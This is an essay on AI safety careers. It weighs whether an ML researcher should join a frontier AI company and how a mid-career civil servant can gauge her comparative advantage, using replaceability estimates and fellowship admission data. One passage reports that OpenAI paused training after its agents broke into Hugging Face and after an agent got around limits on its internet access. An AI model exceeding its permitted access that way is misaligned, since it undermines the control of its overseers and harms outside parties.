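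## Should someone with machine-learning skills join a company building superintelligence?

Suppose a former student of our mathematician has a doctorate in machine learning and an offer from a leading AI company. Unlike her, he wouldn't need years of retraining. But the skills that would make him useful to AI safety could also help the company build a technology he considers dangerous.

In the interview that Baez published in 2011, Yudkowsky wanted the most capable people either to work for a cautious AI project or to stay out of the field. He didn't want to attract people to AI in general. He still thought that safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, and he guessed that the first AI to improve itself past some threshold would win everything, so cautious projects needed every advantage they could get. Baez raised the concern that if cautious people avoid a dangerous line of research,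 the people who pursue it will be less cautious than average.

For Yudkowsky, caution meant knowing how to get an AI's values exactly right before building one that could improve itself. No leading company in 2026 claims to know that. So the student has to consider being a cautious person at a company that may not be cautious enough, an option Yudkowsky didn't offer.

### What he could do there

Some safety research is easier to do inside these companies. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that employees may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than researchers elsewhere. They also work alongside the people who can put their results into practice. If the student found a better way to detect deception in a model, his company could use it on its next model.

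The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a research job at Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic in November 2025. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he went to help write the specification of how Claude, the company's AI model, should behave. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that the company might play an important part in this, and that nobody has an adequate plan for preventing it. He writes that a wiser world would not yet allow any company to build superintelligence.

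Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he thinks a company at the frontier can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as sharing evidence of danger in its own models, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He also thought he was especially suited to the job. One reader found it incredible that someone could write a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then conclude the opposite. But Carlsmith's worries are mostly about what the industry is doing, and he can accept all of them and still think his own work at Anthropic reduces the risk.

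An employee may also influence other companies through their employer's policies. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which tied the development of more powerful models to safety measures, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. But a company can drop a policy that persuaded someone to join. The Straits Times reports in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) that Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks.

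80,000 Hours also rates these jobs among the best sources of career capital for AI safety. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that advises against joining any of these companies, disagrees. It argues that people good enough to be hired can already do high-quality research elsewhere, and that high turnover and scarce mentoring make the companies poor places to learn. This argument is persuasive for research skills, especially for someone with a doctorate, but less so for knowledge of how the companies make decisions, which is hard to learn from outside.

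The pay is high enough for someone with machine-learning skills to donate a lot. This is a weaker reason to join than it would have been a few years ago, because AI safety may soon have more money than it can easily spend.

### What he might make worse

The forum post argues that most of the safety research companies do either helps them build more powerful systems or gives them an excuse to continue. It doesn't claim that a company would force the student to work on capabilities. One example of such research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and it also helped turn them into products that people would buy.

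80,000 Hours uses the same example and accepts that the method arguably sped up the whole field, but it guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how much a safety researcher's work also advances capabilities, which neither has measured.

Carlsmith's presence could also make Anthropic look safer than it is. He wrote at length about his disagreements with the company, partly to show readers how limited his endorsement was. This may work for people who read the essay, but a customer or legislator is more likely to learn only that someone well known for worrying about AI now works there.

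The job may also change his judgment. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees can come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do. Pay that rises with the company's value adds to the pressure. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

Carlsmith took precautions against some of this. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he intended to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. These make it easier to resign, but they can't guarantee that he would notice when he should.

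### How many hours sooner?

To compare the harm with the good, we need a rough idea of how much one researcher could speed AI up. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that someone worried about AI would do little harm by taking a capabilities job. The expert observed that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the number by 1/6,000.

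With some simplifying assumptions, we can convert the fraction into a length of time. Suppose superintelligence is six years (2,190 days) away and progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Someone who does average capabilities research throughout those years would bring it forward by 2,190/6,000 = 0.37 days, or about nine hours.

If an average capabilities researcher makes superintelligence arrive nine hours sooner, the safety field loses nine hours of research. If 2,000 people work on AI safety, which is plausible for late 2026, one more average safety researcher adds 2,190/2,000 = 1.1 days of the whole field's work, or about 26 hours. So a safety researcher who also speeds up AI as much as an average capabilities researcher would still leave the safety field 26 − 9 = 17 hours ahead.

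The table applies this to several jobs. The numbers in the second and third columns are invented, and their units are the average safety researcher and the average capabilities researcher, respectively.

| Job | Safety work | Speed-up | Net effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 0 | 5 | −45 hours |
| Alignment research with some spillover | 1 | 1 | +17 hours |
| Alignment research that greatly improves the product | 1 | 5 | −19 hours |
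| Security | 0.5 | 0 | +13 hours |
| General operations | 0 | 0.3 | −3 hours |

The two alignment researchers are equally good at safety and differ only in their spillover. In the model, three times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, so an average safety researcher does more good than harm until their spillover reaches about three times an average capabilities researcher's work. A spillover of five times that work isn't absurd, since someone with a leading company's models and computing power may achieve much more than a typical conference author.

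The six years don't affect whether the net effect is positive or negative, because a longer wait increases the speed-up and the safety contribution in the same proportion. The result depends much more on whether an hour of delay is worth an hour of safety research. The anonymous expert thought that bringing AI forward today reduces safety only a little, which may be right if most useful research has to wait for stronger models. 80,000 Hours adds that slowing AI now might make later progress more sudden, as Bostrom suggested a pause might. But governments also need time to prepare, and counting their lost hours would raise the estimated harm from the speed-up.

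The calculation also assumes that the student's company affects the date. According to the forum post, the most reckless developer sets the pace, so nobody can slow AI down from inside a more careful company. If so, helping a careful company that isn't in the lead doesn't speed AI up much either, unless other companies race harder in response to its success or copy its discoveries.

He should also compare the job with what he could do elsewhere. Suppose he would be the alignment researcher with some spillover, but could instead do safety research with no spillover at a nonprofit. The nonprofit would be the better choice if he could do more than about two-thirds as much safety work there.

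### Who takes the job if he doesn't?

If the student declines, the company loses only the difference between his work and the next candidate's. But whether he does more good by accepting can depend on what that candidate would do if the company didn't hire them.

Suppose the job is the alignment post that greatly improves the product, and the next candidate would improve it just as much but do no useful safety work. On the figures above, the student's effect in the post is −19 hours and the other candidate's is −45. If that candidate would leave AI after missing out on the job, the student improves matters by 26 hours by accepting, even though the work itself is harmful. If the candidate would do the same work for a rival company, the effect of −45 hours occurs anyway, and accepting adds the student's −19.

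"Someone else would do it" is a good argument for taking the job only if the displaced candidate then does something less harmful. In a booming industry, a candidate narrowly rejected by one AI company may soon join another. 80,000 Hours doubts the argument for a related reason: high salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so another able person increases the amount of work that gets done. It also thinks the company's choice is some evidence that the person hired would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.

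The forum post instead objects that "better me than the alternative" assumes a safety-minded engineer won't advance capabilities more than the person he replaces. Its writer wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on an engineer not being too good at his job. There is also a moral objection that doesn't depend on the numbers. 80,000 Hours thinks that if the student believes the work is harmful, common sense gives him a strong reason not to do it himself, whoever would do it otherwise.

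The student's effect in a safety job also depends on where the runner-up goes. If the runner-up for an alignment post joins METR instead, the student has in effect added a researcher to the field. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to Anthropic as a whole. He thinks the world would be worse without the company, but warns that anyone imagining such a world has to consider what all its employees would be doing instead.

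### Which jobs, according to the advisers?

80,000 Hours' overall recommendation is "it's complicated", but its advice on particular jobs is fairly definite. It favours alignment research, other technical safety research, information security, some policy research, and work on the rules for releasing models safely. It advises people to avoid most other jobs, including capabilities research, sales, fundraising and general operations, unless they greatly trust the company's leadership.

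80,000 Hours last revised this advice substantially in August 2024. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a forum post introducing the revision, Koehler (2024) explains that events since June 2023 had made the organisation more concerned about people working for these companies. 80,000 Hours also discloses a possible source of bias in its guide. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the organisation's largest funder, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

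Security is the easiest of these jobs to justify. Theft could put even a reckless company's models in the hands of more reckless people. 80,000 Hours therefore guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial no matter how responsible the company is, but it thinks the value of communications jobs depends on whether the company deserves to succeed.

Policy jobs are harder to judge. Company staff understand the technology, and 80,000 Hours says they contributed to the American executive order on safe AI. But they are also helping to write rules for their own employer and its competitors, so the same job could strengthen a good law or weaken it, depending on what the company wants at the time.

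An operations job can be useful if it supports a safety team, but most openings of this general kind serve the business, and the number is growing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found a fast increase in jobs that involve bringing products to customers. The student also can't assume he will get the job he applied for. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other jobs.

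80,000 Hours turned its focus towards AI in 2025 and has since narrowed its job board. In July 2026 it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). Someone who starts with the job board could easily overlook the list of AI jobs to avoid.

The forum post makes no exception for safety jobs. It describes policy and technical governance as the most urgent and neglected work, and recommends preparing concrete proposals for when governments are ready to act. One reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly thought he could achieve more by working toward an international treaty. Carlsmith supports restraining AI development, but he thinks people also have to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe.

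The two sides disagree about joining AI companies, but as alternatives both recommend METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which work on technical safety, and the think tank RAND. 80,000 Hours also recommends government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Because these bodies can't match the companies' salaries, a good applicant may be harder to replace there. If the student has an offer from one of these places and would do nearly as much good work there as at an AI company, he can accept it without deciding which side is right about the companies.

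### What can employees change?

Employees have forced at least one major decision. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for allegedly being dishonest. He returned after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. A company can replace one researcher but not most of its staff. In this case, however, the employees used their power against the board, whose job was to oversee the company.

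They had less success with military contracts. The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions* reports that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in February 2026 asking their leaders to support Anthropic. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Google later signed a deal with the Pentagon that Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought lacked binding limits on either.

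Turner had gathered support from more than 250 colleagues for a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). He resigned in July. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner points out that these assurances don't bind it. Despite his expertise, detailed proposal and colleagues' support, he didn't get the limits he wanted.

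Other resignations had different causes. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes two from February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, said it had become difficult to ensure that the organisation's principles really guided its actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company an incentive to manipulate users. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants.

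Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI (Huamani, 2026), and he accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. By then, his post had more than 115 million views.

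Coxon had no secret to reveal. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). His case weakens one of the forum post's objections to joining in order to sound the alarm, that companies will keep the important information for senior staff. But it supports another objection, that a person can usually sound the alarm only once. Coxon also could not have known beforehand that news of his resignation would spread so much further than news of Sharma's.

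Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk that began with Coxon's post and grew with the chief executives' statements. Coxon may have affected when the executives spoke, but not whether they held these views. Amodei had already signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July, and Anthropic had suggested in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, according to *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary).

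He can't have caused OpenAI's first training pause, because it came before he resigned. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September, employees at several companies had been urging executives to stop, which may have made the decision easier. But *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributes that pause to another incident, in which an agent got around limits on its internet access. The public record links both pauses to failures of control, and doesn't show that staff pressure caused either.

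The same caution applies to the researchers who moved into safety and alignment work at OpenAI during 2026. They could have volunteered or been told to move, and an employee who was there at the time can't take credit for the change without knowing which.

Executives who agree with their staff also face obstacles. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, that they feared breaking competition law if they agreed to pause together, and that Chinese companies might overtake them. A petition can't remove those obstacles, but it may help persuade a government to remove them.

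Some employees are now trying to organise before the next dispute through the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the coalition, asked people to consider whether they should leave, and asked those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. If hundreds of researchers agreed in advance to stop work when their company broke a particular commitment, the company couldn't replace them as easily as it replaced Turner or Coxon. The student would add to that leverage by joining, but only if he was prepared to stop work too. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to change a company from within, so he should accept the offer only if the research would be worth doing even if nobody listened to him.

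## How can a person find out where their own advantage lies?

Helen, an invented civil servant, is 36 and has a degree in statistics. She has worked for twelve years in her country's health department, where she measures whether hospital programmes work and explains the results to ministers. She thinks superintelligence probably matters more than hospital waiting times, but doubts that she could be of any use. She is considering joining the government team that regulates AI, doing policy research at a think tank, testing AI systems for a nonprofit, or working for a bank and donating much of her pay.

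Helen can't know what everyone else could achieve in each of these jobs, so she has to judge her comparative advantage from rougher evidence, some of which she already has.

### Starting from what she does well

In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021), Karnofsky, who had made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, recommends that people start from their aptitudes, or broad kinds of skill, instead of from a cause or a particular job. (Longtermists are people who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future.) Whether a suitable job comes up in a given cause is largely luck, so someone who fails to get one learns little about how good they would have been at it. People can try out most aptitudes almost anywhere and later use them on more than one problem.

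He describes nine aptitudes. For seven of them, the table gives a way to try the work and what he would count as being on track:

| Aptitude | How to try it | Signs of being on track |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running organisations | Take any available job at a small, promising organisation that is growing | Raises, promotions, and impressive colleagues who would give a glowing reference |
| Politics and bureaucracy | Take almost any job in the institution and do well by its standards | Fast promotion, in a way of life the person can keep up for years |
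| Research on the big questions | Study one question deeply, publish an answer and discuss it | Several new and important points that respected readers accept |
| Communication | Work in journalism or public relations, or start a blog or podcast | Success by the ordinary standards of that work |
| Founding organisations | Start one, but only with a strong idea of what it should do | Sound finances, no clear disasters and good recruits in the first two years |
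| Building communities | Organise meetings and introduce people to each other | At least ten regulars, a few of them very promising, within one to three years |
| Software engineering | Take a course, then almost any engineering job | The same signs as for running organisations |

The other two are information security and academia, which are closer to ordinary career paths.

Helen has already spent twelve years on the second test. If she has been promoted faster than most people who joined with her and still likes the work, she has much better evidence about her fit for it than about her fit for research. Karnofsky guesses that even an excellent research candidate needs a year of full-time effort, or two to three years at one day a week, to reach most of the milestones he sets. If AI arrives as early as some forecasters expect, the part-time test could use up much of the time she has before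 then.

Karnofsky thinks people with the same aptitude differ so much that these differences probably matter more than which aptitude a person picks. He says any ranking of the aptitudes would be a wild guess. His rule of thumb is to minimise N, the number of people who are more in demand than you for the same aptitude. The rule is useful, but it leaves out how many people the work requires. If 40 statisticians are more in demand than Helen and employers want 100, she will find a place. But if three people are more in demand than she is for the one job of advising the minister on AI, she won't get it.

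A person can also combine two aptitudes. Karnofsky advises against pursuing several at once early in a career, and prefers starting with one and adding another when it would complement the first. Helen, for example, combines statistics with knowledge of government. Many people are better than she is at one of these, but fewer are better at both.

### Asking the people who hire

Hiring managers know more about the other candidates than Helen does, so 80,000 Hours suggests asking them how much she would achieve in the job and how much the others would. To get a number, she can ask what yearly donation would be worth as much to the organisation as her work.

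Suppose she asks the think tank and the nonprofit, and both answer frankly:

| | Think tank | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Helen's work | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| The next candidate's work | $240,000 | $130,000 |
| Difference | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| What the next candidate would add elsewhere | $100,000 | $0 |
| Total gain if Helen takes the job | $160,000 | $120,000 |

Going by the difference alone, Helen should join the nonprofit. But 80,000 Hours also recommends asking what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. The think tank's second choice would go to another useful organisation, while the nonprofit's would go into advertising. Once she counts this, the think tank is the better choice by $40,000 a year.

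The donation question can mislead Helen if the two organisations have different amounts of money. If a large grant halves the good that another dollar does at one of them, that employer should name twice the sum for Helen, although her work is worth no more than before. 80,000 Hours accepts that the answers are very rough and need adjusting for how much each organisation achieves per dollar. The large donations that people expect from Anthropic's staff could make this adjustment substantial.

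Managers may also flatter an applicant they want to recruit, and before the interviews they don't know who the next candidate is. Helen will learn most if she asks after receiving an offer. In *The career and the community* (Ngo, 2019), Richard Ngo gives a version of the question that she can consider on her own. He asks how much worse an organisation's sixth-best applicant is than its fifth-best, and whether that gap is bigger than the difference the fifth-best could make by working elsewhere. In a field with hundreds of applicants for some jobs, the gap may often be small.

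### Compared with whom?

Helen could easily misjudge her skills by comparing herself with the wrong people. 80,000 Hours worries that members of the effective altruism community compare themselves with their friends, who are often good at the same things. Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 people who might do AI policy work, 50 are better at statistics than Helen, and ten of those 50 are among her twelve closest friends. She is one of the worst statisticians in her group of friends, although she is in the top 6% of the pool.

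The same mistake can keep a person from noticing a skill at all. Everyone in Helen's office knows how a bill becomes law and which official can quietly stop it, so she may not think of this knowledge as a skill. Greg Lewis, a doctor who researched the impact of medical careers for 80,000 Hours, concluded that practising medicine wasn't how he could do the most good. His medical training was ordinary among doctors but rare among the community's researchers, which was one reason he considered research on biological risks.

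But Helen would also be wrong to compare herself only with effective altruists if other people apply for the same jobs. For a post regulating AI, her competitors include lawyers and economists from other departments who have never heard of effective altruism. Some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance, which leaves her with fewer competitors. For a remote research job, she might compete with statisticians from all over the world.

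### How much does a test reveal?

Applying to a training programme seems like an obvious way to test for an advantage. MATS, the best-documented programme, places about 120 fellows at a time with mentors in AI safety research. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions data, counts 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%. The offer rate was 6.4% for people interested in empirical research, 5.4% for technical governance and 3.8% for policy and strategy (applicants could choose more than one area).

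Other programmes are at least as selective. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal Research puts the acceptance rate for its own fellowship at about 3.5% and reminds readers that their chance may be higher than the average. Pivotal has an interest in attracting applicants, but the point is correct. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on data Zurek had not yet published.

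With rates this low, a rejection is weak evidence about the applicant's ability. Suppose Helen gives herself a 30% chance of being good at AI policy research, and a fellowship admits 15% of the applicants who would be good at it and 3% of those who wouldn't. She should raise her estimate to 68% if it admits her, but lower it only to 27% if it rejects her. Even five such rejections would leave her at 18% if the programmes judged her independently. They probably don't, because they look for similar things, so the rejections should lower her estimate less than that.

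An application may also be a poor guide to how well someone will do the work. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, from the same set of analyses, compares the applications of fellows in three earlier groups with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The analysis summarizes this as less than 25%, but the figures for two of the three groups are higher.

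As a statistician, Helen would be wary of the higher figures. The 34% figure comes from only 67 fellows, and the analysis lists about nine features of each application. Nine columns of random numbers would explain about 14% of the variation among 67 people on average. She would also notice a bias in the other direction. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so the data can't show how well applications separate good candidates from the many who were turned away.

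The timed coding test was a particularly weak part of the selection process. The project's overview, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), reports that in three separate groups, scores on the test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Someone who fails it has therefore learned little about how mentors would rate them.

Applying still takes little time compared with changing careers. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes a 22-hour application to MATS that didn't lead to an offer. The general form took four hours, applications to particular mentors took 13, the coding test took two and a trial task took three. In summer 2026, only 36% of applicants reached the stage of applying to mentors. If the form still takes four hours and everything after it another 18, the average applicant spends about 11 hours. That is a reasonable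 use of Helen's time, since she would learn a lot from an acceptance. Across all applicants, the total is about 185 hours per offer.

She would learn more from failing at a small project than from succeeding. Suppose she spends her evenings for two months writing a paper about how regulators could check AI companies' safety figures, and an experienced researcher reviews it. If 80% of people who would be good at the work pass such a review, and 30% of the others do, passing raises her estimate of her chance of being good at it from 30% to 53%, and failing lowers it to 11%. She would also find out whether she enjoys writing alone for that long, which Karnofsky expects to be the hardest part for many people.

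Employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. An introductory course is even shorter and probably reveals more about interest than ability. It would be useful to Helen mainly because she knows little about AI and could quit after a few weeks without losing much.

### What do employers say they lack?

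Helen could save some of this effort by finding out which skills are scarce. The most detailed recent evidence comes from MATS itself, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. In *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, it reports that organisations working on AI safety are short of senior researchers who can supervise others, so they can't train many beginners and instead hire people who need little supervision. They also rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study.

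BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that they struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Most employers in any field would like such people, so job advertisements are a useful check. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count excludes the big AI companies and jobs filled without advertising.

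Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's estimate of the whole field's size in 2025, though some will complete more than one fellowship.

MATS and BlueDot both train people for these jobs, so they gain if donors believe the field lacks talent, and MATS's report ends by asking for donations. The shortage of supervisors is a more believable finding, though, because it is awkward for an organisation that mostly supplies people who need supervising. The conflict of interest is easier to see in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how newcomers should improve their skills. The leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. 80,000 Hours both advises people who want these jobs and advertises the jobs, and leaders tend to recommend programmes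 they already know.

The demand for experience is good news for someone in her mid-thirties like Helen. It also supports Ngo's advice that new graduates spend their first few years building career capital, often outside the organisations they hope to join. Ngo guessed that new graduates take six months to two years to become useful enough to make up for the effort of supervising them, and that a few years elsewhere might make the same person over ten times as valuable. He was very uncertain about the second figure, and he wrote in 2019, when fewer people expected powerful AI within a decade.

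Governance is closer to what Helen does, but the evidence there is much weaker. MATS interviewed fewer people in that area, and they said the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government, because many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make decisions. People learn most of this by working in government, so MATS suggests placing fellows in government offices. Zurek found almost no public information about what governance organisations need. Some unpublished data she saw pointed to a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

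If this is right, Helen already has what training programmes find hardest to teach, and an introductory course could start to teach her what she lacks. Zurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy, and at least a few of them left places unfilled, perhaps because too few applicants met the requirements. The guide *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants* lists the GovAI Fellowship and Talos for people with some background who want a first real project, and Horizon and RAND's fellowship for those who are further on. It describes this sorting as partly guesswork. Helen may not need a fellowship if her government will transfer her to its AI team.

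Two other shortages could matter to people unlike Helen. Zurek reports that organisations struggle to find senior operations staff, because most candidates have either the experience or the commitment to AI safety but not both. She also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and that good projects go unfunded because these people lack time to assess them. Zurek had been in the field for four months when she published the review, and warns that much of it relies on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS.

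### When somebody better arrives

A shortage that Helen reads about today may be gone before she has the skill to fill it. Within a few years, the effective altruism community went from asking for web developers to asking for AI strategy researchers, and then for operations staff. One member gave an example of how following such requests can go wrong. C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations is the higher priority, so C takes the operations job and D does research. Later, someone better than C at operations joins, but by then C finds it hard to return to research.

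Whether C made a mistake depends on how soon E arrives. Suppose D produces 10 units a year in either job, so C produces 15 in operations and 17.5 in research. There is one operations post, and because good operators are scarce, a unit of operations work is worth twice as much as a unit of research. With C in operations and D in research, their combined output is worth 2 × 15 + 10 = 40 a year. If they swap jobs, it is worth 2 × 10 + 17.5 = 37.5, so putting C in operations gains 2.5 a year.

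When E takes over, whoever was in operations moves to research and produces nothing during a year of retraining. The lost output is 17.5 if that person is C and 10 if it is D, a difference of 7.5. C's move to operations therefore produces a net gain only if E takes more than three years to arrive. If C could keep up with research on the side, the retraining would be shorter and the net gain would come sooner.

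80,000 Hours advises people to consider who will join a community later as well as who is in it now. As a community grows, its members will probably become more like the general population, so skills that are rare in the general population are likely to stay scarce the longest. 80,000 Hours gives knowledge of biological risks as an example. Knowledge of one government's health department is also rare, but Helen has to check that somebody will still want it.

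A person's own work can also change where their advantage lies. Yudkowsky spent years trying to build a movement around superintelligence directly, and by his own account he got nowhere. He concluded that people couldn't follow the argument without first learning to reason about probabilities and large numbers, so he began to teach that. When he started LessWrong in 2009, he banned discussion of Friendly AI for the first two months so that it wouldn't crowd out other topics. By 2011 he was reporting that the Singularity Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began teaching. The growth may have had other causes, but several people who later worked on AI safety first encountered the subject on his forum.

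Teaching suited both Yudkowsky's abilities and the field's needs. He was good at explaining mathematics but had little advanced training in it. A colleague who had trained for competitions once took 30 seconds to prove a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. When almost nobody worked on the problem, one good explainer could bring in several better mathematicians. The more of them he brought in, the less the field needed his own mathematics. He still planned to finish a book on rationality, study mathematics for at least a year and then return to research for good.

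### What stays scarce when AI does the research?

A machine may now turn out to be better at a job than the people doing it, as one was in Anthropic's experiment of April 2026. Even before that experiment, the employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. They expected to need more people who can choose promising research questions, make strategic judgments, work well with others and direct AI systems.

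Their reason came partly from experience with programming. Senior engineers notice when an AI has designed a program badly and correct it, while junior engineers often accept the result and have to rewrite it later. So automation may raise the standard beginners have to meet. Becoming senior may also get harder, if people learn to spot bad work by doing the junior jobs that are disappearing.

A calculation shows how automation could change Helen's own advantage. Suppose evaluating a policy takes her 100 hours, 60 for analysing data and 40 for meetings with the officials who have to act on the results. AI then cuts the analysis to 6 hours, including the time she needs to check it, and leaves the meetings as they were. The table shows how much more a person could get done than Helen by being twice as fast at one part:

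| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast at analysis | 43% more | 7% more |
| Twice as fast at meetings | 25% more | 77% more |

With AI, Helen gains far more by getting better at the meetings than by improving her statistics, though before AI, improving her statistics would have helped her more. Her statistics still help her catch the AI's mistakes, and missing a serious one would undo most of the benefit of the hours she saved.

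The result depends on which part of the work AI speeds up. If officials start to consult AI systems directly and need fewer meetings, Helen's advantage will shrink again. Other analysts can see the same change coming and may move into work with officials, which would make that skill less scarce. The employers' expectations are also only forecasts. When a reader asked MATS how well its similar 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that nobody had formally checked, though the report's main categories still seemed sound.

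Helen therefore has good reason to try the government's AI team first, ideally on a one-year secondment that lets her return to the health department. The work would use the aptitude she has the best evidence for, and she could take an introductory course and write her paper in the same year. If the paper goes well and the think tank makes an offer, she can then ask about its next-best candidate. If she turns out to be no better at regulating AI than a lawyer on the same team, she will have lost a year and can go back to measuring whether hospital programmes work.
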